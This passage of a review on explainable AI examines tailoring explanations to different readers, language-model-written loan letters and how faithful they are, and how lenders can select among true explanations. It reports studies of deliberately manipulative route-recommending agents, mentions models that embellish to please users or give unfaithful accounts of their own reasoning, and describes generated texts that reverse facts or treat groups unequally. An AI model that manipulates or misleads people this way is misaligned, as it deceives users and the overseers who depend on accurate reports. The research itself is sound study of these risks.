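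Preferences didn't vary detectably with how much people said they knew about AI. The advantage of text over the graph was significant among self-described experts but not among non-experts. There were only 11 non-experts, so this is weak evidence that the groups need different formats.

In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues compared lay and expert readers of visual and textual explanations. The lay readers preferred the visual explanations but performed better with the text. Delarue and colleagues point out that in their own study it was experts who performed better with text. In both studies, people did not perform best with the format they preferred. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, also examined combinations of pictures and text. These might avoid the choice between what people like and what helps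 them, although they give people more to read.

The amount of detail people want in an explanation may not depend on how much they know. Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, quizzed 58 people about office programs and web browsers and asked how much detail they wanted in explanations of the software. They found no relationship between quiz scores and the detail people wanted, so the survey does not support the common assumption that people who know more want more detail. Most people wanted short, moderately detailed text. The survey covered everyday software rather than AI decisions, and most respondents were men recruited through personal contacts.

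An explanation can also improve decisions without being easy to follow. In an experiment on loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that counterfactual explanations were less understandable than other kinds but led to more accurate decisions. Explanations based on the importance of each input did not improve accuracy. The counterfactuals made people rely more on the AI when it was right, so people may have made better decisions without understanding the model better.

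Researchers nevertheless often ask people only how they feel about an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an experiment with explanations written by a language model, studied perceived understanding and perceived trust. Such ratings can show whether people will put up with an explanation, but they are a poor substitute for testing what people understood. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, measured perceived and actual understanding in 149 people and found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.014). Perceived understanding came from a single question, a noisy measure, but the correlation should still have been well above zero if people were good at judging their own understanding. People who thought they understood the system tended to trust it slightly more (r = 0.20), while actual understanding had almost no relationship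 with trust (r = 0.03).

### Is it worth personalizing explanations?

Nimmo and colleagues set out mainly to test whether age, gender, personality or experience with AI affects how people respond to explanations. Their participants, aged 18 to 67, spent 20 minutes checking a program that flags toxic internet comments. For each comment, a LIME explanation showed the ten words that had mattered most to the program's decision, and participants could correct the words' weights. They then answered 12 questions about the system, worth up to 15 points.

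Only age and openness, a personality trait associated with curiosity and new ideas, predicted participants' actual understanding. Scores were 0.055 points lower for each year of age, so a 65-year-old would score about two points less than a 25-year-old. They were also about half a point lower for each extra point of openness on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers were cautious about the openness result because their ten-item personality questionnaire measures the trait poorly. Age and the five personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. Gender and experience with AI predicted neither actual understanding nor trust.

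Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they warn that fine-grained personalization could become a "rabbit hole". They suspect that researchers study age, gender and personality partly because the data is easy to get from recruitment platforms or short questionnaires. Personalizing explanations by these traits would require users to fill in a questionnaire, which is hardly worthwhile for a system they use once. A designer who knows that older people scored lower still doesn't know what to change for them.

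Much of this argument is convincing, but the experiment can't rule out that personalization helps, because every participant saw the same kind of explanation. Two personality types might score equally well with lists of words even though one would do better with examples and the other with counterfactuals. Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind. They also cite an experiment by Takami and colleagues on a system that recommends learning materials, in which explanations based on personality worked better than conventional ones. Personalization may therefore still help, but those who want to collect personality data now need to show that it does.

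Studies of other traits haven't made a strong case for tailoring explanations to them. The loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* compared several kinds of explanation among people with high and low need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. It found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or mental effort. The results for gender are inconsistent. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of counterfactual explanations, men understood the model less well than women and relied on it less. The researchers hadn't designed the study to compare men and women, and they suggest that something they didn't measure may account for the difference. For example, people who are more anxious about AI might read explanations more carefully.

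These findings don't really conflict with the experiments on expertise, because Nimmo and colleagues chose a task that needs no special knowledge and recruited hardly anyone with much experience of AI. On a ten-point scale, nobody rated their experience above 6, and nearly everyone was between 1 and 4. The study therefore shows little about doctors reading X-rays or AI students reading a robot's numbers. Nimmo and colleagues recommend studying the differences between larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators, before adapting explanations to individuals.

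Knowledge of the subject is also a more promising basis for tailoring because, unlike a personality score, it indicates what to change. Someone who can't tell a pneumothorax from pneumonia needs to know what the highlighted area should look like. A doctor already knows that, but needs a clear warning if the explanation is unfaithful. But the evidence is incomplete. Han and colleagues measured trust, and Ford and Keane tested only one kind of explanation, so neither experiment showed that experts and novices would understand more if each group received a different kind.

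The invented lender could run such a test by randomly assigning the breakdown or the counterfactual to officers and applicants, then asking everyone whether the refused applicant would have got the loan with debts of 15,000 euros instead of 20,000. The correct answer is no, because the score would still be only −1.5. The lender would learn more about which explanation each group needs from a few questions like this than from asking people whether they had understood.

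## Language models that rewrite one explanation for many readers

If the lender's test showed that officers and applicants need different explanations, someone would have to write two for every refusal. Language models make this easy. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose a three-level system. A technical method explains the decision, people with relevant expertise refine the explanation, and a language model puts it into plain words for everyone else. Many systems leave out the middle level and pass the technical explanation to the language model.

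### From attributions to a letter

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. A predictive model estimates an applicant's risk, and SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the estimate. The researchers put the three largest contributions into a prompt for a language model. The prompt also describes the data, explains SHAP values, lists the applicant's figures next to typical figures for accepted applicants, and sets rules for content and style. One of the resulting letters tells a German borrower that the 48-month term they requested is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and that their credit history counted in their favor.

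These texts all address the person the system turned down. A developer can adapt them for other readers by describing the reader in the prompt and rerunning the last step.

The hypothetical lender could do the same. Relative to an applicant with zero for everything, the refused applicant's income contributed +6, the debt −6, the missed payment −4 and the year at the address +1. If the lender kept only the three largest contributions, the language model would not receive the address. Suppose instead that the model receives the full record, with all four contributions, the reference case, the cutoff and the single changes that would each have led to approval. It might then write these three texts.

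| Reader | Text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "We could not approve your loan. Without the payment you missed in the past year, we would have approved it." | the address; the debt, which took away more points than the missed payment; the other changes that would have been enough |
| Loan officer | "The score was −3, and approval requires 0. Income added 6 points and time at the address added 1. Debt took away 6 and the missed payment took away 4." | the reference case; the changes that would have brought approval |
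| Regulator | "The applicant had lived at the address for one year. With four years there and the same finances, the lender would have approved the loan." | the debt and the missed payment; any figures on other applicants, which were never in the record |

All three texts are true, but the officer's version, which looks the most complete, leaves out what the applicant was compared with. Time at the address added one point compared with an applicant who had just moved in, but subtracted three compared with someone who had the same finances and had stayed four years. An officer who reads only that it "added 1" may conclude that the address helped and not suspect that it could have decided the case.

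A language model that has to avoid jargon may well cut the reference case because it sounds technical. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt written for a system that answers questions about a text. The prompt has a rule against adding facts that the evidence lacks, but it also has a rule against mentioning scores, which removes information.

Rewriting an explanation can also add causal claims. Suppose the model writes to the applicant, "You missed a payment, which suggests that you may have trouble repaying a loan." That is a claim about the applicant rather than the formula, and the lender may have no evidence for it. "Your debts led you to miss a payment" would be worse, because the contributions don't show how one input affected another. Van den Bulck and colleagues regard cause-and-effect links as part of what distinguishes a narrative from a list of scores written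 out in sentences, so the risk is inherent in narrative explanations.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) warns that when a language model both makes a decision and explains it, asking it to speak as an underwriter and then to write to the applicant can change the decision as well as the explanation. The invented lender avoids this because its formula sets the score before the language model explains it.

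### How faithful the text remains

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a pipeline of this kind on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They combined SHAP and LIME attributions and passed the four most important factors to a small language model. They prompted it to write two or three sentences without jargon or numbers, and set it to always pick the most likely next word. In one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, although the attributions showed that they lowered it. An applicant who acted on that text could have made their position worse.

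This is one case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so it doesn't give an error rate. Pratama and Tseng connect the failure to instability in the attributions. Part of their evidence is that income pushed the risk estimate in its more common direction in only 53% of cases, which they compare to a coin flip. But an input measured against a typical applicant should change direction from one applicant to another, since a high income lowers the estimated risk and a low income raises it. The figure is better evidence that a language model will often be wrong if it writes what usually sounds right about income without checking the sign of the attribution it received.

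Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five larger or newer language models on 400 people with unfavorable predictions about credit, jobs or education. Certain input values sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the errors were too. These differences between groups disappeared with a more faithful language model.

The researchers also varied whether the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex, age or race, which the predictive model had not used. When it did, the language models explained less to some groups, or described their cases more negatively. These groups have historically faced discrimination or are stereotyped as having worse outcomes. Withholding the characteristics removed most of these differences. This is a problem for tailoring, which depends on describing the reader. A lender that mentions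 an applicant is a recent migrant, so that the model will use simpler language, might get a letter that also explains less.

Developers can check the text after the model writes it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value that a narrative gives each input. The system then compares these with the SHAP table, and the writing model corrects any mismatch. This check should catch reversals like the one Pratama and Tseng found. It is less suited to a sentence like "Your debts led you to miss a payment", which contains no rank or value to compare.

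Another measure is how much of the evidence a text covers. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of explanations for clinicians, the generated narratives covered 94% of the total size of the SHAP contributions. They also scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.56 for the raw SHAP output. That is a good result, but a text with high coverage can still leave out something important. The invented applicant's contributions have a total size of 6 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 17, so a letter that mentioned everything except the address would cover 16 of the 17, also 94%.

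*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports the most detailed check of model-written explanations. ELIA is a web application that analyzes the internal workings of a language model and displays the results as charts, which a second model describes in words. The software splits each description into separate claims and checks them against the data behind the chart. Between 86.8% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of chart.

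Claims about numbers are compared directly with the data. For more abstract claims, the model that wrote the description also judges whether they are plausible given the data, a conflict of interest that the developers tried to limit with strict rules. One approved claim was that the model under study had focused heavily on certain words, which had a "pivotal role" in its output. The reason given was that these words contribute to the grammar and coherence of the sentence, which is a fact about English and would be true whatever the model had focused on. The scores therefore mix faithfulness with plausibility.

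AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also rewrite explanations when they show users a summary of a model's reasoning. The model's written reasoning may be unfaithful. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added two numbers by carrying the 1, and an accurate summary of that account would still misdescribe how it added them.

### Fitting the text to the reader

The simplest way to adapt an explanation is to name the audience in the prompt. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) compared this with a method that changes the model's internal computation. They collected answers from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including those for biologists, philosophers and game developers, and identified each group's typical style and knowledge. Game developers, for example, often include code in their answers.

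A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to including code, the researchers gave the model the sentence "You include code snippets" and then its negation, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They added up such differences for a group's most typical attributes, giving more weight to the more typical ones. The result is a steering vector s, which they add to the activations a while the model writes:

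â = a + λs

λ sets how strongly the vector pushes the text toward the group. The table shows results for Qwen 7B on 97 science questions. The first score is a classifier's estimate of how clearly the text belongs to the intended group. Guessing among the eleven groups would give 0.09. The second score is the share of factual claims that a reference source supports. It is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute figure.

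| Method | Fit to group | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Naming the group and listing its attributes | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| The same prompt plus steering by attributes | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Naming the group plus an earlier steering method | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Naming the audience in the prompt barely changed the text, and whenever a text fit its audience better, it was less accurate. Nine experts from three of the groups rated explanations of 50 questions on a five-point scale. They found the attribute-steered texts better tailored than texts from prompts that only named the group (4.2 against 3.1), but less plausible (3.9 against 4.6) and, on average, less helpful (3.6 against 4.0). For example, a steered answer explaining to game developers how DNA works was mostly about organizing game code. The experts did not see texts from a prompt that listed the attributes without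 steering, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the steering itself contributed.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that infers how much a reader knows. The system gives a language model the wording of the reader's question and a record of how they typed it, including pauses, speed and deletions. It also gives the model ten of the reader's earlier questions, each with the reader's rating of their own expertise. The model uses this information to pick one of five levels from novice to expert, and a second prompt sets the detail and vocabulary of the answer to match.

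Forty students asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The system's estimates differed from the students' own ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. But the earlier method was a weak baseline, because students rated themselves as novices on 651 of the questions and always guessing "novice" would have been off by only 0.95 on average across the whole dataset. Without the typing record, the system's error was 0.49, so the record helped less than one might expect.

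Satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.4 out of 5 when answers matched the expertise that students reported. Sixteen of the students later rated answers to 522 of their questions, and their satisfaction averaged 3.59 without adaptation, 3.98 with the inferred level and 4.01 with the reported level. Asking people how much they know therefore worked about as well as inferring it. Asking also doesn't require a record of their typing, which Park and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy concerns and could disadvantage people with motor impairments. Inference would save people from answering the same question repeatedly, but the system can't infer the expertise of an applicant who only reads a single letter, because the applicant has typed nothing.

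Readers can also choose how complex an explanation should be. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly with a background in science or engineering, a chat program with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. The researchers then had several models from 2025 answer 98 scientific questions, each in five versions for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

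The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, used more unfamiliar words at every step up the scale for 46% of the questions. GPT-5.1 did so for only 5%, although it almost always wrote longer answers at each step. Five versions in random order would pass this test less than 1% of the time, so 46% is well above chance, but readers who moved the slider up would still quite often get an easier text. When the levels ran from a child to an expert, the best result rose to 80%.

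Sliders like this one can also remove facts that readers need when the explanation concerns a decision such as a loan refusal. Thirteen of the 16 participants expected simpler versions to contain less information, and the researchers count a model as successful if it provides more facts at each higher level. An applicant who chose the simplest letter because they read slowly could therefore lose the sentence about the address. A letter can state that fact in simple words, so a lender should let readers set the vocabulary separately from the content.

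### Feeling informed

An August 2026 experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether generated text helps people read the charts and heatmaps that XAI methods produce. Its 128 participants saw seven of these images, each once alone and once with a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The descriptions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read descriptions by an older model, showed similar gains. People who rarely used XAI tools gained the most.

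Almost all the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. The researchers note that people may have understood more, or that logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. Their measures can't distinguish the two because participants didn't have to predict an output or find an error. Someone who read Pratama and Tseng's reversed explanation might also have felt they understood the model perfectly.

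The descriptions also contained information that the images didn't. The prompt required them to include a practical benefit and any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text about a faulty circuit board included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't explain anything about this circuit board. The experiment also didn't test tailoring, because the prompt required one text to suit non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers.

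Eidt and Feldhus tested what people understood by asking 18 computer science undergraduates three multiple-choice questions about each of ELIA's three pages. Novices got 95% right, people with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that ELIA reduced the barriers for novices. But with so few people and such easy questions, the study was very unlikely to find a difference. The scores also can't show whether the text helped, because no group used the charts without it and participants often relied on the person running the session for context.

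### The case for "Explanatory AI"

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that explanations for users should have a different purpose from explanations for developers. They reserve the name XAI for research on how a model reached its output, and propose "Explanatory AI" for systems that help people see why a recommendation makes sense in their situation. A loan officer might use a list of how much each input contributed to satisfy an auditor, and a narrative to explain the decision to the applicant.

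Such systems would prioritize what Meske and colleagues call contextual plausibility over exhaustive detail. The proposal treats faithfulness as a separate requirement, so a system couldn't simply tell people whatever they find convincing. An explanation should also be factually correct, agree with accepted professional knowledge and support a responsible decision. It may leave out a secondary factor if everything that remains is true of the model, but it may never give a reason that the model's logic doesn't support. Under this rule, the lender could shorten its letter but could not say that the missed payment suggests trouble repaying.

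The proposal rests partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses wanted concrete advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague, and none of them asked how an algorithm worked. This is good evidence that technical detail doesn't help someone in the middle of a shift. The interviews provide little evidence about people who want to challenge a decision, because the nurses mostly talked about documentation and care tasks. Meske and colleagues illustrate their design with mock-ups and have not yet tested whether it improves understanding.

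The AI experts were more cautious. One warned that a language model may embellish its answers to please the user. Another pointed out that it can also add correct information that was not part of the original decision. For example, it might tell the regulator that people who have just arrived in a country can't have lived at an address there for long. The lender's record contains nothing about migration, but the sentence is true and the regulator needs it. A ban on additions would remove it, so it would be better to mark which statements come from the record and which are background.

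Critics of generated narratives object that fluent text hides what it leaves out. A SHAP chart is hard to read but looks technical and incomplete, whereas a well-written paragraph looks complete. Pratama and Tseng argue that fluency can make a wrong reason for a credit decision more persuasive than the correct one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such narratives as cues that lead people to trust a system, rather than aids for making decisions. These concerns are a good reason not to judge an explanation by how well it reads.

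The rule from Meske and colleagues answers the objection about false statements, provided that someone checks the text, but it is much weaker on omissions. They let domain experts and the organization using the system decide which factors an explanation must always mention. Here that organization is the lender, which may prefer not to mention the address. The applicant's version in the table would pass because everything in it is true of the formula.

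## Choosing among several true explanations

A lender can describe its formula truthfully and still choose which true things a refused applicant hears. It does this partly by picking a reference case and by picking one counterfactual out of several. The applicant usually sees only the explanation the lender chose, and so can't tell what the alternatives were.

### Two reference cases for one refusal

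The refused applicant (I = 3, D = 2, M = 1, Y = 1) scored −3. Each input's contribution to that score is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has I = 3.5, D = 1.5, M = 0 and Y = 5, and so scores 7 − 4.5 − 0 + 5 = 7.5. Suppose also that the lender has approved several people who were new at their address. They match the average applicant except that Y = 1, so they score 3.5.

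| Input | Measured from the average applicant | Measured from approved newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1 | 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1 |
| Debt | −3 × (2 − 1.5) = −1.5 | −3 × (2 − 1.5) = −1.5 |
| Missed payment | −4 × (1 − 0) = −4 | −4 × (1 − 0) = −4 |
| Years at address | 1 × (1 − 5) = −4 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Total | −10.5 | −6.5 |

Both columns are correct, since 7.5 − 10.5 and 3.5 − 6.5 both equal −3. In the first, the address counts against the applicant as much as the missed payment does. In the second, the address contributes nothing because the applicant and the reference group have the same value for it. A lender could reduce any input's contribution to zero by choosing a reference case that matches the applicant on that input.

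An applicant who asks why the lender approved other newcomers but not them should get the figures in the second column. The same figures mislead an applicant who only wants to know what lowered the score, because a zero next to the address seems to show that the address didn't count.

Real lenders have a similar choice. US law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes two methods that the official interpretation of the rules suggests for finding them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. Suppose the people who barely passed the invented lender's test averaged I = 3, D = 1.5, M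 = 0.5 and Y = 1, for a score of 0.5. Measured from them, the missed payment contributes −2, the debt −1.5, and income and address nothing. The second method would therefore leave out the address, which the first would put joint top of the list of reasons. The paper adds that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

According to the official commentary from the CFPB, the US agency for consumer finance, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. In the commentary's example, a notice may list "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Most people would correctly guess that the residence was too short. Guessing would be harder with a complex model, which might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five.

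As one remedy, *The Explanation Game* argues that the recipient should deliberately choose the reference case, since it works like a foil. This is a good rule for a loan officer, who knows which comparisons are worth making, but an applicant who doesn't know that the address matters can't be expected to ask for a comparison with settled residents.

Showing more than one comparison would also help. *The Explanation Game* computes a separate attribution for each reference case and then summarizes them, while existing methods report only the mean. If half the lender's applicants had been at their address for one year and half for nine, the address contribution of −4 would be the mean of 0 and −8. An applicant who saw both figures would know that the address counted heavily against them compared with some people and not at all compared with others.

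### Disclosing one counterfactual

Any one of the four changes would have won the applicant the loan, and the lender can also choose which to disclose. Barocas and colleagues point out that counterfactuals and principal reasons both work by highlighting a few inputs and withholding the rest. This is meant to give applicants back some control over decisions about them, but it also gives whoever picks the inputs a power that the law hardly regulates.

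Their main example is the interest rate. A lender decides the rate as well as whether to lend, so a counterfactual has to specify a loan at a particular rate. The lender could ask the applicant which rate they want, choose the one it thinks is right for them, or choose the most profitable one. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan doesn't learn how to get a cheaper one, and may not realize that one was possible.

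Barocas and colleagues also worry about counterfactuals that focus on what is easiest to change. Such advice is useful, but it can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something the person can't change, and leave them thinking the outcome was under their control.

An omission can harm even someone who only wants practical advice. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough. The applicant finds a job in another city that pays exactly that, moves there, and applies again while the missed payment still counts. The new score is 9 − 6 − 4 + 0 = −1, and the lender refuses again. The advice was true as long as everything else stayed the same, but the applicant didn't know that this included the address. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with length of employment, which falls to zero when someone changes jobs to earn more.

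A lender with good intentions would still find the choice difficult. Which change is easiest depends on the applicant's health, family and plans, and a lender that collected all this information in order to give better advice would be intruding on their privacy. Disclosing all four counterfactuals would leave the choice to the applicant, but it would also give away much of the formula. An extra 15,000 euros of income, 10,000 euros less debt and three more years at the address each close the same gap of three points. Anyone who knew that the score was a weighted sum could divide the gap by each change:

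3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, 3 ÷ (−1) = −3, 3 ÷ 3 = 1

These are the weights of income, debt and address, and the person could work out their ratio even without knowing the size of the gap. Larger models would take many more answers to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist such disclosure anyway. The lender therefore has a respectable reason for saying little, which makes it hard to tell when it is also withholding information for a worse reason.

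### When accepted methods disagree

So far the lender has used one method at a time, but data scientists often use several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the sizes of contributions weren't comparable between methods. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a loan denial for which one explanation gave a bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one.

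The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

The refused applicant's two most important inputs are the missed payment and the address when measured against the average applicant, but the missed payment and the debt when measured against approved newcomers. The two explanations have one of their two inputs in common, so their agreement is ½.

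Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on criminal records, German credit data, news articles and photographs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their most important regions. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. The methods also tended to disagree more when the model was more complex or had more inputs.

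Practitioners had no accepted way to settle these conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

These measures don't show why two explanations differ. At least one explanation may be wrong because its method approximated the model badly. Krishna and colleagues suspect that this happens more often as models become more complex. But the explanations may also answer different questions, as the two columns for the refused applicant do, and then both can be right. Even opposite signs don't prove an error, since the year at the address counts for or against the applicant depending on the reference case. More accurate methods would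 reduce only the disagreements caused by bad approximation.

### Who gains from the choice

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, consider how a company could use this freedom. They compare the explanations several counterfactual algorithms gave for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset with 14 inputs. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14, including the applicant's sex. By switching algorithms, a lender could bring any input into the explanation. It could also adjust an algorithm's settings, or rerun a randomized algorithm until it produced a convenient explanation. The model and the data stay the same, and the explanation remains technically correct.

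The freedom to choose among true explanations does little harm when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing, as when a company's data scientists debug their own model. Goethals and colleagues focus on cases where interests conflict and suggest three motives for abusing this freedom: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money.

Companies that want to avoid liability may resort to fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. They may also use explanations to shift blame. Martens and colleagues imagine a carmaker that explains a crash of its self-driving car by pointing to the poor condition of the road. The road may well have contributed, but the carmaker doesn't mention that the car braked late.

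A prejudiced lender could discriminate through its letters without changing the formula. Suppose two applicants have the same figures as the refused applicant. The lender tells the one it likes that paying off 10,000 euros of debt would have been enough, and tells the other that earning 15,000 euros more would have been enough. Both statements are true of both people. The first applicant has probably received much more useful advice, but neither could discover this without seeing the other's letter.

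Researchers have examined the profit motive in the most detail. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a market in which companies sell advertising space next to their explanations. In their example, an automated system rejects Sally for a job interview. The employer could truthfully tell her either that she would have got the interview if she had known the programming language Python, or that she would have got it with an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would cost her far less, but a business school might pay more for the advertisement.

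Greene and colleagues simulated this market with German credit records. They assumed that clicks on advertisements linked to four of the inputs, such as housing and employment, were worth ten times as much as other clicks. They then had a counterfactual algorithm search first for explanations containing those inputs. When they scaled the results up to a year of US credit card applications, projected revenue rose 110%, from $4.5 million to $9.4 million. That figure depends heavily on the assumed tenfold difference, and the market was hypothetical. The more solid result is that the algorithm could often find a true explanation containing one of the valuable inputs when it was set to search for one.

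They also created what they call spam explanations by adding a valuable but unnecessary input to every explanation that lacked one. The invented lender could write, "If you had not missed a payment and had earned 40,000 euros, we would have approved your loan." This is true, since the score would be 8 − 6 − 0 + 1 = 3, but it could mislead the applicant into thinking the higher income was also necessary.

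None of this shows how often companies abuse their choice of explanation. That would be hard to find out, because a company acting in bad faith and one using ordinary technical judgment can send the same letter. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a gray area between accident and fabrication, in which people knowingly exploit a method's limitations. Auditors and regulators struggle to distinguish this from an honest choice of method.

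### Persuading drivers to take a slower route

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations designed around people's preferences could persuade them to act against their own interests. In their scenario, a shop owner pays for an AI system to send drivers past the shop. The 50 participants, recruited online, saw maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time. They had no other information about the roads. They chose a route, received a recommendation from one of several AI agents, and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, and the agents gave no genuine reason for taking it.

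The researchers based four agents on findings in Miller's review about what people expect from explanations. A fifth, Agent X, also made a false recommendation in its own interest, but avoided the deceptive strategies and ranked the routes by speed in a plain table. At the end, participants chose which of the first four agents, if any, they would install in their car.

| Agent | What it did | How often people changed route | Would install it |
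|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | wrote at length about traffic signals, topography and so on, truthfully but without adding anything useful | over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | compared its route only with worse ones | over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | discussed general formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | flattered the driver's taste | 18% | 4% |
| Agent X | showed a table of routes ranked by speed | 10.7% | – |

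The contrastive agent is the closest to the lender, because it misled people through its choice of foils. It compared the route it was promoting with longer, slower ones and ignored any that were as good or better. Suppose the routes take 12, 14, 17 and 20 minutes, and the shop is on the 14-minute one. The agent can truthfully say that its route is three minutes faster than one alternative and six minutes faster than another. But if a driver who had picked the 12-minute route asked why they should take the shop's route instead, no honest answer would favor the shop. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil, which would have prevented the agent from misleading people in this way.

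Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their route at least once. This is less alarming than it may seem, because everyone had several chances to switch. Even someone who switched at the plain table's rate of 10.7% would have a 68% chance of switching at least once in ten independent choices. The switching rates for each agent are more informative, and the difference between the first two agents and the next two was statistically significant.

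The experiment shows that an explanation can change people's choices without giving them a good reason to change. Participants switched even though the travel times were on the map. A refused applicant has no comparable information to check an explanation against, and so is less likely to notice what it leaves out.

It is harder to say why people switched. Some may have assumed that a system that discussed traffic signals had information about the roads that the map didn't show, which would be reasonable with a real navigation system. Nobody had to drive the route they chose, so a few extra minutes made no difference to them. Unlike the contrastive agent, Agent X also used a table, ranked the routes and gave no explicit explanation, so its lower rate can't be attributed to the absence of selected foils alone.

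This test also involved more than selection, because the contrastive agent used true comparisons to support a false claim, that its route was the better one. The lender's letter contains no such claim. The agents were also rather crude versions of Miller's findings. Praising someone's "refined sensibilities", for example, has little to do with fitting an explanation to their beliefs, so we can infer little from the sociable agent's weak performance about a system that knows what its users believe.

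Masters and colleagues conclude that designers should help people make comparisons for themselves instead of giving them contrastive explanations. This seems right for a choice among four routes, where a table with one column of times contains everything that matters. It is less practical for a loan model with hundreds of inputs, where someone has to decide what goes into the table.

### If every explanation selects

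Defenders of tailored explanations can reply that these objections would count against every explanation, since all explanations leave things out. Miller's review found that people expect them to. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) adds that what an explainer selects depends heavily on the explainer's goal. The philosopher Emily Sullivan goes further and argues that falsehood doesn't in itself make an explanation bad, because scientists routinely use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions that bring out what matters. By the same reasoning, it should be acceptable for an explanation to leave something out when doing so is useful.

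A lender can't give a neutral explanation by telling the applicant everything. A full list of each factor's contribution still depends on a reference case, and the formula doesn't explain why the lender chose to count years at an address. A longer explanation may not solve the problem either, since the exhaustive agent persuaded people about as often as the agent with the selected foils.

But the reply only shows that selection isn't always wrong. The comparison with approved newcomers is a good answer for an applicant who asked about other newcomers, but it misleads one who wanted to know whether their address had hurt them. The figures are the same in both cases, so checking them against the formula can't show whether the explanation is misleading. Any test of honest selection must also account for what the recipient was trying to find out and what they would have done with the missing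 fact.

A single letter may not be enough to judge by, either. Suppose the lender always compares newcomers with other newcomers, and everyone else with the average applicant. Each letter would be accurate, and the lender could defend each comparison as fair because it is between similar people. But no letter to a newcomer would ever give the address as a reason, even though it hurts newcomers most. Applicants couldn't detect this from their own letters, but a regulator could by comparing a few hundred letters.

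## Do convincing explanations help people judge correctly?

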